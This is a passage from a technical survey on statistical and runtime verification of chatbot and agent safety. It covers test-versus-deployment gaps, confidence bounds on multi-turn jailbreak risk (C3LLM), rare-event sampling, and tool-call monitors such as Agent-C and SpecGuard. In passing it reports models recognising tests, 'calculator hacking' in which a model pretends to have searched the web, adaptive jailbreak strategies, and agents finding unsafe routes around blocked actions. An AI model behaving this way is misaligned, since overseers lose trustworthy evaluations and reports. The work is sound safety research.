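Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that probabilities measured from prepared states are also upper bounds on the probabilities in deployment. They call this the *transport assumption* and say that their audit does not test it. For conversations, the best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared traditional tests with real use of ChatGPT.

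When GPT-5.2 judged whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seem to have made the tests easy to recognise. The result shows that test states are easy to tell apart from states in real use, so applying a p measured in tests to users requires further argument. It does not prove that the language model behaves better when it detects a test.

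Williams and colleagues propose starting from real conversations instead. They cut a recorded conversation after one of the user's messages, let the new language model write the next response, and have a grader check it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as tests at nearly the same low rate as real ones. Across several releases, the predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates later observed.

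The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse, and concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own recorded conversations and found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

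Errors of this size have a large effect when the per-turn probabilities of safety are multiplied together. Suppose a developer measures a failure rate of 0.0005 per turn, just low enough for a 99% chance that all 20 turns of a conversation are safe. If the true rate is 2.5 times as high on every turn, that chance drops to 97.5%, and if it is 21 times as high, to 81%.

Outside researchers can use public conversations, with some loss of accuracy. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

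Testing on real conversations makes the test states more representative, but it still gives an average rate for one population and one turn, while p has to be a minimum over histories. Each simulated response also follows a history partly written by an older model. In deployment, the new model would be responding to its own earlier answers after a few turns, which may lead to states that the recordings do not contain. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, so this difference may matter little for average rates. They are more cautious about rare events, and point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. An adversary who knows how to trigger that failure can produce it in the next conversation.

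## What can be guaranteed by sampling whole conversations?

The bounds in the previous section start from single turns, so they need an assumption about every history that a turn can follow. A tester can do without this assumption by running complete conversations and checking each one against the requirement. This is *statistical model checking*, which Dettori and colleagues applied to their model of therapy sessions. It works on a real system too. Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, note that it only requires a system that one can run. For a conversation, the procedure has four steps:

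1. Fix a distribution of users, such as a simulated user with known habits, and run one 20-turn conversation with the language model.
2. Have the judge label every turn, and evaluate the temporal-logic formula on the finished transcript. The conversation either passes or fails.
3. Repeat this n times, starting afresh each time, and count the failures.
4. Compute a confidence bound on the probability that another conversation from the same source would fail.

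Sampling whole conversations does not require mapping the language model's histories to abstract states, so it avoids the errors that come from merging histories. Legay and Delahaye confirm that checking a requirement with a time limit does not need the Markov property. In the example with two kinds of "safe so far", a chain fitted to three-turn transcripts predicted a 31% probability of harm by turn 20, when the true probability was 77%. If a tester instead runs 100 conversations of 20 turns and 77 reach harm, the 95% interval is about 67% to 85%. The method also works when the failure rate changes with the turn number, because every conversation runs to the end.

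The formula can express any property that can be checked on a finished transcript, such as "a refusal stays in force until the request changes". It cannot easily contain one probability inside another, as in "the conversation never reaches a point where the probability of harm within five turns is above 0.1". A transcript shows only one continuation from each point, so the tester would have to run many more from every point to estimate that probability.

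### From a count to a bound

The standard choice for step 4 is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose x of n conversations fail. The upper limit U is the failure probability at which a result of x failures or fewer would have a probability of only 2.5%. The lower limit L is the one at which x failures or more would have a probability of 2.5%. If x = 0, L is 0 and U follows from

(1 − U)^n = 0.025, so U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

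For 50 conversations without a failure, U is 0.071. Fifty clean conversations are therefore compatible with harm in one conversation out of 14.

A tester who only needs an upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side and solve (1 − U)^n = 0.05.

| Upper limit on the probability of harm | Clean conversations needed | Responses, at 20 turns each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 1,180 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 5,980 |
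| 0.001 | 2,995 | 59,900 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | about 600,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 60 million |

The number of clean conversations needed is about 3 divided by the limit. For a limit of 0.01, the 299 conversations contain almost exactly as many responses as the 5,962 single-turn samples in the previous section, which aimed at the same 99% safety over 20 turns. The bound from whole conversations requires no assumption about untested situations, but it covers only the users the conversations came from.

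*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews the tools in this field and finds that many use methods that either miss the true value more often than their stated error rate allows or need far too many samples. The usual textbook interval, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, misses too often. After 50 conversations without harm, the estimated error is zero, so the interval puts the probability of harm at exactly 0. The Okamoto bound, also known as Hoeffding's, is sound but would need about 150 million conversations to support a limit of 0.0001, against 30,000 for Clopper–Pearson.

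Looking at the results before deciding when to stop also breaks the guarantee. Suppose a tester plans 299 conversations but, after seeing one failure, continues to 473, where a single failure would still support an upper limit of 0.01. A system with a true failure probability of 0.01 passes this two-stage test 7.6% of the time, not 5%. Budde and colleagues warn more generally against sampling until the interval is narrow enough.

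Legay and Delahaye describe a sound way to stop early, Abraham Wald's sequential test. The tester chooses one probability of harm that is clearly acceptable, say 0.001, and one that is clearly not, say 0.01. After each conversation, the tester updates a ratio, the likelihood of the results so far under the second value divided by their likelihood under the first. A clean conversation multiplies the ratio by 0.991, and a harmful one multiplies it by 10. With error rates of about 5%, the tester accepts the system when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19. If every conversation is clean, the tester accepts the system after 326 conversations, and each harmful one adds about 254 to that number. If the true probability lies between 0.001 and 0.01, the tester may end up either accepting or rejecting the system.

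### C3LLM

The fullest application to conversations is C3LLM, which bounds the probability that a language model gives dangerous help during a five-turn conversation. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) presented it in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* at the ICLR conference in 2026.

The main experiments cover 68 scenarios from a public benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. Each scenario has a harmful goal. Three language models wrote questions that approach the goal indirectly, through people or books connected with it, and Wang and colleagues kept 100 questions per scenario. They then joined two questions with an edge if the similarity of their embeddings was between 0.4 and 0.8, so that neighbours are related without being near-copies. A random process on this graph picks the five questions of a conversation, in one of four ways:

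- *Random with jailbreaks* draws questions from the whole set and puts a jailbreak text in front of each with probability 0.2.
- *Graph path* moves from each question to a random neighbour that it has not used yet.
- *Graph path to target* does the same, but the last question has to be one of those closest to the harmful goal.
- *Adaptive* favours neighbours closer to the goal after an answer and neighbours further from it after a refusal, by a ratio of 2.5 to 1.

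Wang and colleagues describe the process as Markov, which is strictly true only if the state includes the questions already used and, for the adaptive version, whether the language model refused.

This finite graph is an abstraction of the user. The language model receives the full text of each question and everything before it, and responds as it would to any user. A hundred questions can form about 9 billion ordered sequences of five different questions, but the width of the interval depends only on the number of samples and failures.

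Wang and colleagues call each combination of scenario and distribution a specification. For each one, they ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the responses, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits across scenarios. The six language models were released between July 2024 and August 2025, so newer ones have replaced most of them.

| Language model | Chemical and biological, adaptive | Cybercrime, random with jailbreaks | Cybercrime, adaptive |
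|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.212–0.488 | 0.721–0.935 | 0.543–0.813 |
| Mistral Large | 0.452–0.735 | 0.652–0.892 | 0.565–0.830 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.146–0.403 | 0.374–0.663 | 0.393–0.682 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.101–0.337 | 0.086–0.314 | 0.318–0.607 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.001–0.106 | 0.028–0.205 | 0.195–0.467 |
| Nova Premier | 0.005–0.137 | 0.000–0.071 | 0.000–0.071 |

DeepSeek-R1's interval of 0.721–0.935 corresponds to 42 or 43 harmful conversations out of 50. Claude Sonnet 4's median interval was 0.001–0.106, which corresponds to one harmful conversation out of 50, under all four distributions in the chemical and biological scenarios. In cybercrime, the adaptive questions raised its typical count to 16 out of 50, a difference that a single safety figure per model would not show.

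These results are stronger evidence of danger than of safety. With 50 conversations, even a language model that never fails gets an interval of 0 to 0.071, which is what Nova Premier got in cybercrime. Wang and colleagues chose 50 because the intervals changed little beyond that, but meeting a requirement of 0.01 takes about six times as many. The 95% confidence level applies to each interval separately, so about 80 of the 1,632 intervals (for six models, 68 scenarios and four distributions) could miss the true value. Amazon, which makes Nova Premier, supported the research with a gift. Wang and colleagues attribute that model's low figures largely to built-in guardrails that often block unsafe content. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, the two models with the highest figures, also helped to write the questions, which may have affected their results.

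Wang and colleagues compared the intervals with more familiar tests. For DeepSeek-R1 in cybercrime, the lower limit was more than 0.05 above the share of harmful answers to single questions in 157 of 160 specifications. Much of this gap could arise because a five-turn conversation gives the model five chances to fail. If each answer were harmful with probability 0.1, independently of the others, 41% of conversations would contain at least one harmful answer. Fixed sequences of five questions are a fairer comparison, and the lower limit was more than 0.05 higher than their result in only 22 of the 160 specifications. In a test on one scenario, longer conversations increased the risk for Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude, but made little difference for gpt-oss.

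### Is a probability a count of dangerous sequences?

Wang and colleagues also convert the bound into a number of dangerous question sequences. If the lower limit is 0.4 and there are n possible sequences, at least 0.4 × n are dangerous. This holds only if all sequences are equally likely and the language model always responds to a given sequence in the same way.

A walk on a graph usually violates the first condition. For example, a graph might have four questions, A, B, C and D, with edges only between A and each of the others. A two-turn conversation starts with a random question and moves to a random neighbour. Of the six possible sequences, the three that start with A have probability 1/12 each. The three that start with B, C or D have probability 1/4 each, because they can only continue to A. If those three lead to harm and the others don't, the probability of harm is 0.75, although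 only half of the sequences are dangerous. In the adaptive version, the chance of drawing a sequence also depends on which questions the language model refuses.

The second condition fails whenever the language model samples its words at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but not after about 1,000 samples per request.

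Each sequence of questions has its own probability of harm, because the language model samples its answers. The interval bounds the average of this probability over the choice of questions. A lower limit of 0.4 could therefore mean that 40% of the sequences always lead to harm or that every sequence leads to harm 40% of the time.

### Users outside the distribution

Legay and Delahaye give a "big warning" that statistical model checking does not work for systems that combine probabilities with free choice. To run a conversation, the tester must fix a rule for how the user chooses, and the resulting bound holds only for that rule. In the four-state example, the probability of harm within 20 turns was 0.042 for a typical user and 0.41 for the worst one. Sampling more conversations with typical users would make the estimate of 0.042 more precise but would not reveal the 0.41.

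C3LLM's lower limits also hold for a determined adversary who has the same questions and jailbreak texts. The adversary can copy the random procedure, so the best strategy must succeed at least as often. This isn't true of the upper limits. Suppose 1,000 of the 9 billion sequences always lead to harm and the rest never do. A random draw then finds harm about once in 9 million conversations, so a test of 30,000 conversations will almost certainly find none, but an adversary who knows one of the 1,000 sequences succeeds every time.

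The intervals also don't apply to questions outside the list of 100 or to ordinary use. Most people never pursue any of the 68 goals, so DeepSeek-R1's figure doesn't estimate how often its conversations go wrong in practice. The judge's errors also affect the count.

### Lumos, a language for specifications

Even a small change to a test, such as a new rule for the user, normally requires rewriting much of the program that runs it. In December 2025, *Lumos* introduced a language for writing the test itself as a short program. The tester defines a graph of questions and mainly uses three commands. *Sample* draws a question from a set with chosen weights. *toEstimate* names the condition to record, for example that a judge found all the responses safe. *estimateProb* runs the program n times from its start to that condition and passes the results to a statistical method such as Clopper–Pearson.

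C3LLM's graph path, cut to three turns, can be written as a program of 12 numbered lines. The program draws a question, then an unused neighbour, then another. Each prompt contains the earlier questions and responses and the new question. Adding one condition turns the program into the adaptive user described in the first section.

Clopper–Pearson assumes that the n results are independent and come from the same distribution. Lumos starts every run from the same program state with fresh random numbers, so its own part of the test meets this assumption. The language model, the judge and any other external tool must also keep nothing from one run to the next and must not change during the test. Lumos requires this but cannot enforce it. If a provider updates a commercial model halfway through, or a chatbot remembers earlier sessions, the interval may be wrong without any error message.

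The program can also record a bound instead of a pass or a failure. *Lumos* combines sampling over prompts with BEAVER, which searches through a language model's possible responses, as described earlier. Suresh and colleagues used the same combination to show, with 95% confidence, that for each of five models, at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their privacy test are risky. The confidence level covers only the choice of prompts, because BEAVER computes its bound for each prompt without sampling.

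### When harm is rare

At the scale of the largest chatbots, even very rare failures matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, so a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would occur about 2,500 times a day. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that with agents running for more than a billion users, one in a billion is not rare enough to ignore. To bound a failure probability at one in a billion by plain sampling, a tester would need 3 billion conversations with no failures.

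*Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples needed by making harm more common and then correcting for it. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the language model by adding a "harmful" direction to its internal activations. They sample from this version and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. If a response has probability 0.0001 in the original and 0.2 in the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as 0.0005. The weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 0.0001.

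The estimate is right on average, but it can be badly wrong in a single test. Suppose half of the probability of harm comes from a kind of response that the unsafe version hardly ever produces. A test with 500 samples will probably miss that kind entirely and report half the true risk, and nothing in the data will show the mistake. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) notes that, in general, it is difficult to formally bound the error without a guarantee that the altered model is perfect.

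Liu, Didier and colleagues leave the language model unaltered and sample more continuations of the unfinished responses that seem to be heading towards harm. Suppose there are 100 unfinished responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and the network's activations suggest that two of them are heading towards harm. The program makes 50 copies from those two and keeps 50 of the other 98. The 50 copies share a weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and the rest share 0.98. If five of the copies end in harm, they add 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002 to the estimate. A bad guess about which responses are heading towards harm makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. The tester can also reuse the same samples after changing the definition of harm, whereas an unsafe version of the model built for the old definition may miss the new kind.

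Neither method gives a Clopper–Pearson bound. Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches a normal distribution as the number of samples grows, but Budde and colleagues consider intervals based on such approximations unsound for finite samples. Both methods also handle only one fixed prompt. Extending them to a conversation requires a rule for the user's next message and access to the network's activations or token probabilities.

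### Sampling or an abstract model?

The backward calculation on an abstract model takes the same time whether the answer is 0.1 or one in a billion. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) describes this as the attraction of exhaustive checking, whose obstacle is the number of states. Sampling is poorly suited to rare events, but *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points out that it avoids the explosion of states and does not rely on the memoryless property. For conversations, the comparison favours sampling more than this suggests, because someone has to estimate the chain's small probabilities from transcripts, which are unlikely to support a figure like one in a billion even if the chain returns it exactly.

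Estimating any probability to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 whole conversations, or 200,000 turns. The chain whose state is the last five labels needed about 73 million turns for the same precision, and its estimate could still be wrong if older history affects what happens next.

Running the language model takes nearly all the computing time in sampling (99% in *Lumos*). In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) simulated about 320 agents who move house according to who their neighbours are. Having just one agent use a language model to classify its neighbours made the simulation much slower but did not change its overall behaviour. At five seconds per response, the 600,000 responses needed for a limit of 0.0001 would take 35 days one after another, or about eight hours with 100 conversations running at once.

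With an abstract model, checking a new question about the same labels takes almost no computation. Saved transcripts offer some of this convenience, because a program can evaluate a new formula on them without running the language model again, but the judge must read them again for a new label. The tester also has to allow for the number of questions. For 95% confidence that ten requirements all hold, each needs 99.5% confidence, which raises the number of clean conversations needed for a limit of 0.01 from 299 to 528. This increase is modest, but it is enough only if the tester chose the ten requirements before reading the transcripts, because a requirement written afterwards to fit them will pass whether or not it is true.

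With sampling, we need new samples to study longer conversations or different users. With an abstract model, we can study both without new samples, by running the calculation for more turns or by replacing the average over the user's messages with a maximum. The quality of the results is limited by the quality of the model's states and transition probabilities.

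## What makes an approximate guarantee useful?

Nobody can check the claim "this chatbot is 99% safe over 20 turns" without knowing which users it covers, how the developer recognised harm and which version of the chatbot was tested. This is true whether the figure comes from sampled conversations or from a finite model. A checkable certificate must include at least the following items, shown with an invented example.

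| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | No response contains working instructions for making a weapon |
| Horizon | 20 turns of a single conversation |
| Users | A simulated user who draws questions from a published list, with published probabilities |
| Judge | A named classifier, which caught 40 of 50 failures that people had labelled |
| System | The version of the language model, its system prompt, its sampling settings and any filter |
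| Confidence | 95%, from 300 conversations, a number the tester chose in advance |
| Untested assumptions | Deployed conversations resemble the tested ones to a stated degree, and the provider did not change the model during the test |

Each certificate in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) similarly holds for a single combination of language model, sampling settings, system prompt and distribution of prompts. That distribution may include jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations, so a certificate can cover hostile users. It does not cover changes in the distribution after the test, such as a new kind of jailbreak.

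The developer also has to state whether the number describes the chatbot or a model of it. The 0.042 from the first section is exact for the four-state chain, whether or not any chatbot behaves like that chain. If the chain's next-state probabilities were within 0.002 of the chatbot's true ones after every history, the earlier formula for accumulated error would add about 0.039 over 20 turns, so the bound for the real chatbot would be 0.081. A Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't need this addition because the sampled conversations come from the chatbot itself.

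### An error budget

Sampling also has gaps, and adding them up shows which one matters most. If a tester runs 300 conversations and the judge flags none, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the probability of a flagged conversation is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%.

The tester wants to bound harm, though, and the judge misses some of it. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relation between the two:

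J = f + (t − f) × p

Here p is the true failure rate and J is the rate at which the judge reports failures. The judge flags a share t of the real failures and, by mistake, a share f of the harmless cases. False alarms can only increase J, so p is at most J/t. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the upper limit on p becomes 0.99%/0.8, or about 1.24%.

Deployed conversations may also differ from the tested ones. The total variation distance between their distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any single event. If 10% of tested conversations involve role-play and 15% of deployed ones do, the distance is at least 0.05. A conversation containing harm is also an event, so if the distance is 0.05, harmful conversations can be at most 5 percentage points more common in deployment than in the test.

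| Source of error | Calculation | Upper limit on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only 300 conversations | 1 − 0.05^(1/300) | 1.0% |
| The judge catches 80% of failures | 0.99% / 0.8 | 1.2% |
| Deployed conversations differ by 0.05 | 1.24% + 5% | 6.2% |

The distance between test and deployment accounts for 5 of the 6.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 would lower the total to 2.2%, while ten times as many clean conversations would lower the total only to 5.1%, and a perfect judge only to 6.0%.

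Nobody can measure this distance by comparing transcripts directly, because almost every transcript is unique. If a classifier can reliably tell the two kinds of conversation apart, the distance must be large, but it may still be large if the classifier fails. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 distinguished traditional tests from real conversations so reliably that the distance between them must be at least about 0.93. The upper limit in the table would then be about 95% for a traditional test, which is too high to be useful.

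Sampling deployment conversations is better. A developer can release the chatbot to a small share of its users and pick 300 of their conversations at random. If the judge flags none, the limit for those users is 1.24%, and the developer doesn't have to add anything for the difference between test and deployment. The limit applies only to the period sampled, so the developer has to repeat the sampling as users and software change.

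How much a change matters depends on its type. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When the mix of requests changed, developers could restore most of the lost precision by reweighting old data, although the system then answered fewer requests. Reweighting could not help when the same requests began to have different outcomes, as happens when a chatbot's language model is updated. Monitoring was also slow to detect such a change. With 2,000 checks, it detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

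The judge's part of the budget is small in this example, but the 80% catch rate is itself an estimate. If the judge caught 40 of 50 known failures, its general catch rate could plausibly be as low as 66%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the judge and another 2.5% for the sample. The limit before adding the distance then rises from 1.24% to 1.8%. The known failures must also resemble those in the test.

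False alarms become a problem when the limit is strict. Suppose the limit is 1%, and the judge flags 80% of failures and 2% of harmless conversations. It will flag 2.78% of conversations if the chatbot is exactly at the limit, and 2% if the chatbot is perfectly safe. To distinguish these cases, the tester has to know the false-alarm rate very accurately. By Feng and colleagues' formula, the tester would need almost 900 human-labelled harmless conversations to give a perfectly safe chatbot a 50% chance of passing, even with unlimited labels from the judge. Having people read every flagged conversation is usually easier, and it removes the false alarms.

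### Which uses tolerate an unsound model?

An unsound model can be good enough when someone checks its output before relying on it, or when only how several results rank against each other matters.

| Use | Is an unsound model acceptable? |
|---|---|
| Ranking language models | Yes, if the gaps between them are larger than the errors |
| Detecting a regression after an update | Yes for raising an alarm, no for clearing the update |
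| Limiting conversation length | Yes for proposing a limit, no for confirming it |
| Warning during a conversation | Yes, with a threshold tuned on realistic cases |
| Approving deployment | No |

*MMLA* (2026), a paper on learning systems with memory, proves that a shift of total variation distance d can reverse any ranking with a gap smaller than 2d. One language model's failure rate may rise by up to d while the other's falls by as much. With d = 0.05, a lead of less than 10 percentage points could disappear in deployment, and collecting more data from the same test would not reduce that risk.

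A developer can look for a regression by running the same simulated users on the old and new versions. In a finite model, a changed transition, say from *probing* to *harmful*, shows where the behaviour changed. A false alarm wastes some of the developer's time reading transcripts. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, since small increases are hard to detect. The developer needs about 1,800 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 2%, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

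A limit on conversation length depends on how risk grows with each turn, and estimates of that growth from short transcripts can be wrong. Suppose the developer in the earlier example with two kinds of "safe so far" accepts a 10% chance of harm. Based on the chain fitted to three-turn transcripts, a five-turn limit would seem acceptable, but the true probability of harm by then is 15%. The longest acceptable conversation is four turns. Sampling whole conversations at the proposed length would reveal the error. Software can enforce the chosen limit exactly by counting turns, although users can start a new conversation.

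For warnings, a score only has to rise before trouble starts, which is why *ProbGuard* could reduce unsafe behaviour without accurate probabilities.

Approval is a harder case because the main evidence is that no failure appeared, and an unsound model can lack failures because it omits them. Feng and colleagues therefore use a hypothesis test that presumes the chatbot is unsafe until the data justify rejecting that hypothesis. A finite model can still help to choose which conversations to run, but the decision should be based on tests of the real system. Even then, a valid limit on the failure rate may be too high to be reassuring. With a limit of 1.24%, a service with a million conversations a day could have 12,400 failures daily.

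### Rules that software enforces

For some requirements, the developer doesn't have to estimate anything. An agent acts on the world through *tool calls*, structured requests to other software such as "look up order 4127". The software that executes these calls can record each one and refuse any that would break a rule.

Suppose a customer-service agent must not look up an order until an identity check has succeeded. In temporal logic, this is (¬lookup) W identified. A small automaton can keep track of it:

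| Current state | Identity check succeeds | Order lookup | Any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| unidentified | identified | violated | unidentified |
| identified | identified | identified | identified |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

*Runtime verification* means checking a rule like this on a single trajectory as it unfolds. After each event, a program called a *monitor* returns a verdict on the trajectory so far. The verdict is false in *violated*, where no later event can change it, true in *identified*, where the rule can no longer fail, and inconclusive in *unidentified*. This takes much less computation than model checking because there is only one trajectory to check. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitoring system for agents, makes each decision about a tool call with one query to an automatic solver.

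If the software checks the monitor before every call and blocks any that would lead to *violated*, the agent can never reach that state, however often the language model proposes a forbidden lookup. The finite model is true by construction because the program that tracks the state also controls the transitions.

Real rules involve data as well as order. The customer who passed the identity check has to be the one who placed the order, and an automaton with three states has no room for names and order numbers. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C to handle such rules. The developer writes them in a small language with terms such as *Before*, *After* and *Forall*, and Agent-C then checks each tool call:

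1. It reads the proposed call and looks up relevant facts, such as who owns the order.
2. It combines the rules, the previous calls and the proposed call into a logical formula, and asks a solver whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules.
3. If the answer is yes, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call and has the language model generate another.
4. After a set number of failed attempts, it issues a harmless call that only records an error.

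Kamath and colleagues prove that if the calls so far comply with the rules, they will still comply after any further call that Agent-C allows. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. The guarantee is weaker for a rule such as "after opening a file, close it". Agent-C allows the language model to open the file because a later call could still close it. If the model stops before closing it, Agent-C can only end the session with an error.

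The Agent-C paper tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 199 customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. In 34 of these tasks, the user tried to get something the rules forbid. On average, the two models kept to the rules in 80.56% of tasks without Agent-C and in 100% with it. The 100% is what the theorem predicts, so it mainly confirms that Agent-C works as designed.

The effect on usefulness was harder to predict. For Claude, the share of ordinary tasks completed within the rules rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in the shop and from 42.0% to 43.5% at the airline. More than half of the airline tasks still failed, though without breaking a rule. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, the average time for an ordinary task rose from 333 to 480 seconds.

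Blocking bad actions does not always work this well. Dantas and colleagues describe another study of tool-using agents, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

Writing the rules correctly is also difficult. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In Kamath and colleagues' test with one small model, however, the rules Claude wrote for the shop worked as well as the handwritten ones.

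The guarantee is exact only for what the software can observe. Some of the rules require the customer's explicit approval, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool that only records that approval. Agent-C can ensure that the record exists before a change goes ahead. But the language model creates the record by calling the tool, and it may have mistaken a hesitant reply for a yes. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out a related weakness in more discriminating rules, which can depend on recorded content that an attacker can write. Agent-C also doesn't check the wording of replies, so it would let through a false promise to a customer.

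### Rules about meaning

A monitor can also track what people say if software first translates their words into events. Gatti and colleagues' RV4Chatbot does this for scripted chatbots by sending each recognised intent and each chatbot action to a monitor. In their example, users arrange a simulated factory floor by chat, and the monitor flags attempts to put a robot in an occupied position. The monitor added no noticeable delay. In the version for Rasa, a popular chatbot platform, it intervenes just after a wrong action rather than before, because this required the fewest changes to the chatbot. The monitor's verdict depends on the intent classifier, so one of the rules requires the classifier to be more than 60% confident. Gatti and colleagues leave chatbots that generate their own text to future work.

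*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) monitors free-form conversations with language models. It records 15 yes-or-no facts about each turn, such as "the user pursues a harmful objective" and "the reply supplies procedural detail". Ten temporal-logic formulas define forbidden patterns. Every pattern includes actual help from the chatbot, so a harmful request alone never raises an alarm.

In one pattern, the user states a harmful objective, then asks the chatbot to continue on the next turn and gets a substantive answer. SpecGuard turns this pattern into an automaton with three states: nothing relevant yet, harmful objective on the previous turn, and violation. SpecGuard holds back each reply until the automata have processed it. Li and colleagues prove that each automaton accepts exactly the sequences of facts that match its formula.

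The proof assumes the facts are correct, but they are extracted by a fixed set of text-matching rules that can make mistakes. On 3,639 English conversations, the complete system detected 96.9% of the violations and falsely flagged 10.7% of the harmless conversations. These conversations came from an existing dataset, so the result doesn't show how well SpecGuard would perform against users who keep rephrasing until the rules miss a violation.

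*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks a different property, namely whether a new statement still has support from earlier in the conversation. Suppose a team chooses a software design on the assumption that its documents will stay short, and later drops that assumption. A reply that still relies on the design should raise a warning. The system keeps a map of which claims depend on which others, and follows the links from a new claim to check whether every claim it depends on still holds. The check takes time proportional to the size of the map.

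In 64 test cases with a correct map, the system followed both direct and indirect links and always found exactly the steps that lost their support when a premise failed. A search of direct links alone was exact in only 13 cases. But in normal use, a language model builds the map by classifying each utterance as, for example, an observation, a hypothesis or a revision. On a 13-turn conversation about a software failure, the best of four language models scored 0.91 out of 1 at this classification, and the worst scored 0.59. The proofs apply to the map, so the verdict can still be wrong if the language model misreads an utterance.

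### Is this verification of the language model?

Agent-C's guarantee can reasonably be called verification. Its theorem covers conversations of any length with any user, including one who types a perfect jailbreak on the first attempt. It requires no confidence level and no assumption about how closely the test resembles deployment. It also still holds after an update to the language model, because the proof assumes nothing about which calls the model will propose. For a shop that wants to be sure refunds go only to an approved account, this is stronger assurance than any number of test conversations could provide.

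The argument against using the word is that the proof would still hold if a program typing random text replaced the language model, so it is not evidence of how the model tends to behave. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules in 13 of the 17 shop tasks with a hostile user, and it would presumably do so again in any product without the same protection. The word is even harder to defend for rules about meaning. Li and colleagues themselves state that SpecGuard checks the observed conversation and does not model-check all possible behaviour. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, likewise describes runtime verification as a complement to verifying a whole system in advance, which it calls impractical for now if the system contains a large language model.

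Agent-C verifies the agent's tool calls. In the customer-service example, the certificate could guarantee that no order lookup comes before a successful identity check, whatever the user or the language model does. It would have to list the assumptions that every lookup goes through the monitor and that the identity check is reliable. If the developer also wanted to promise that the agent never gives harmful advice, the certificate would again need a judge, a sample and an error budget.
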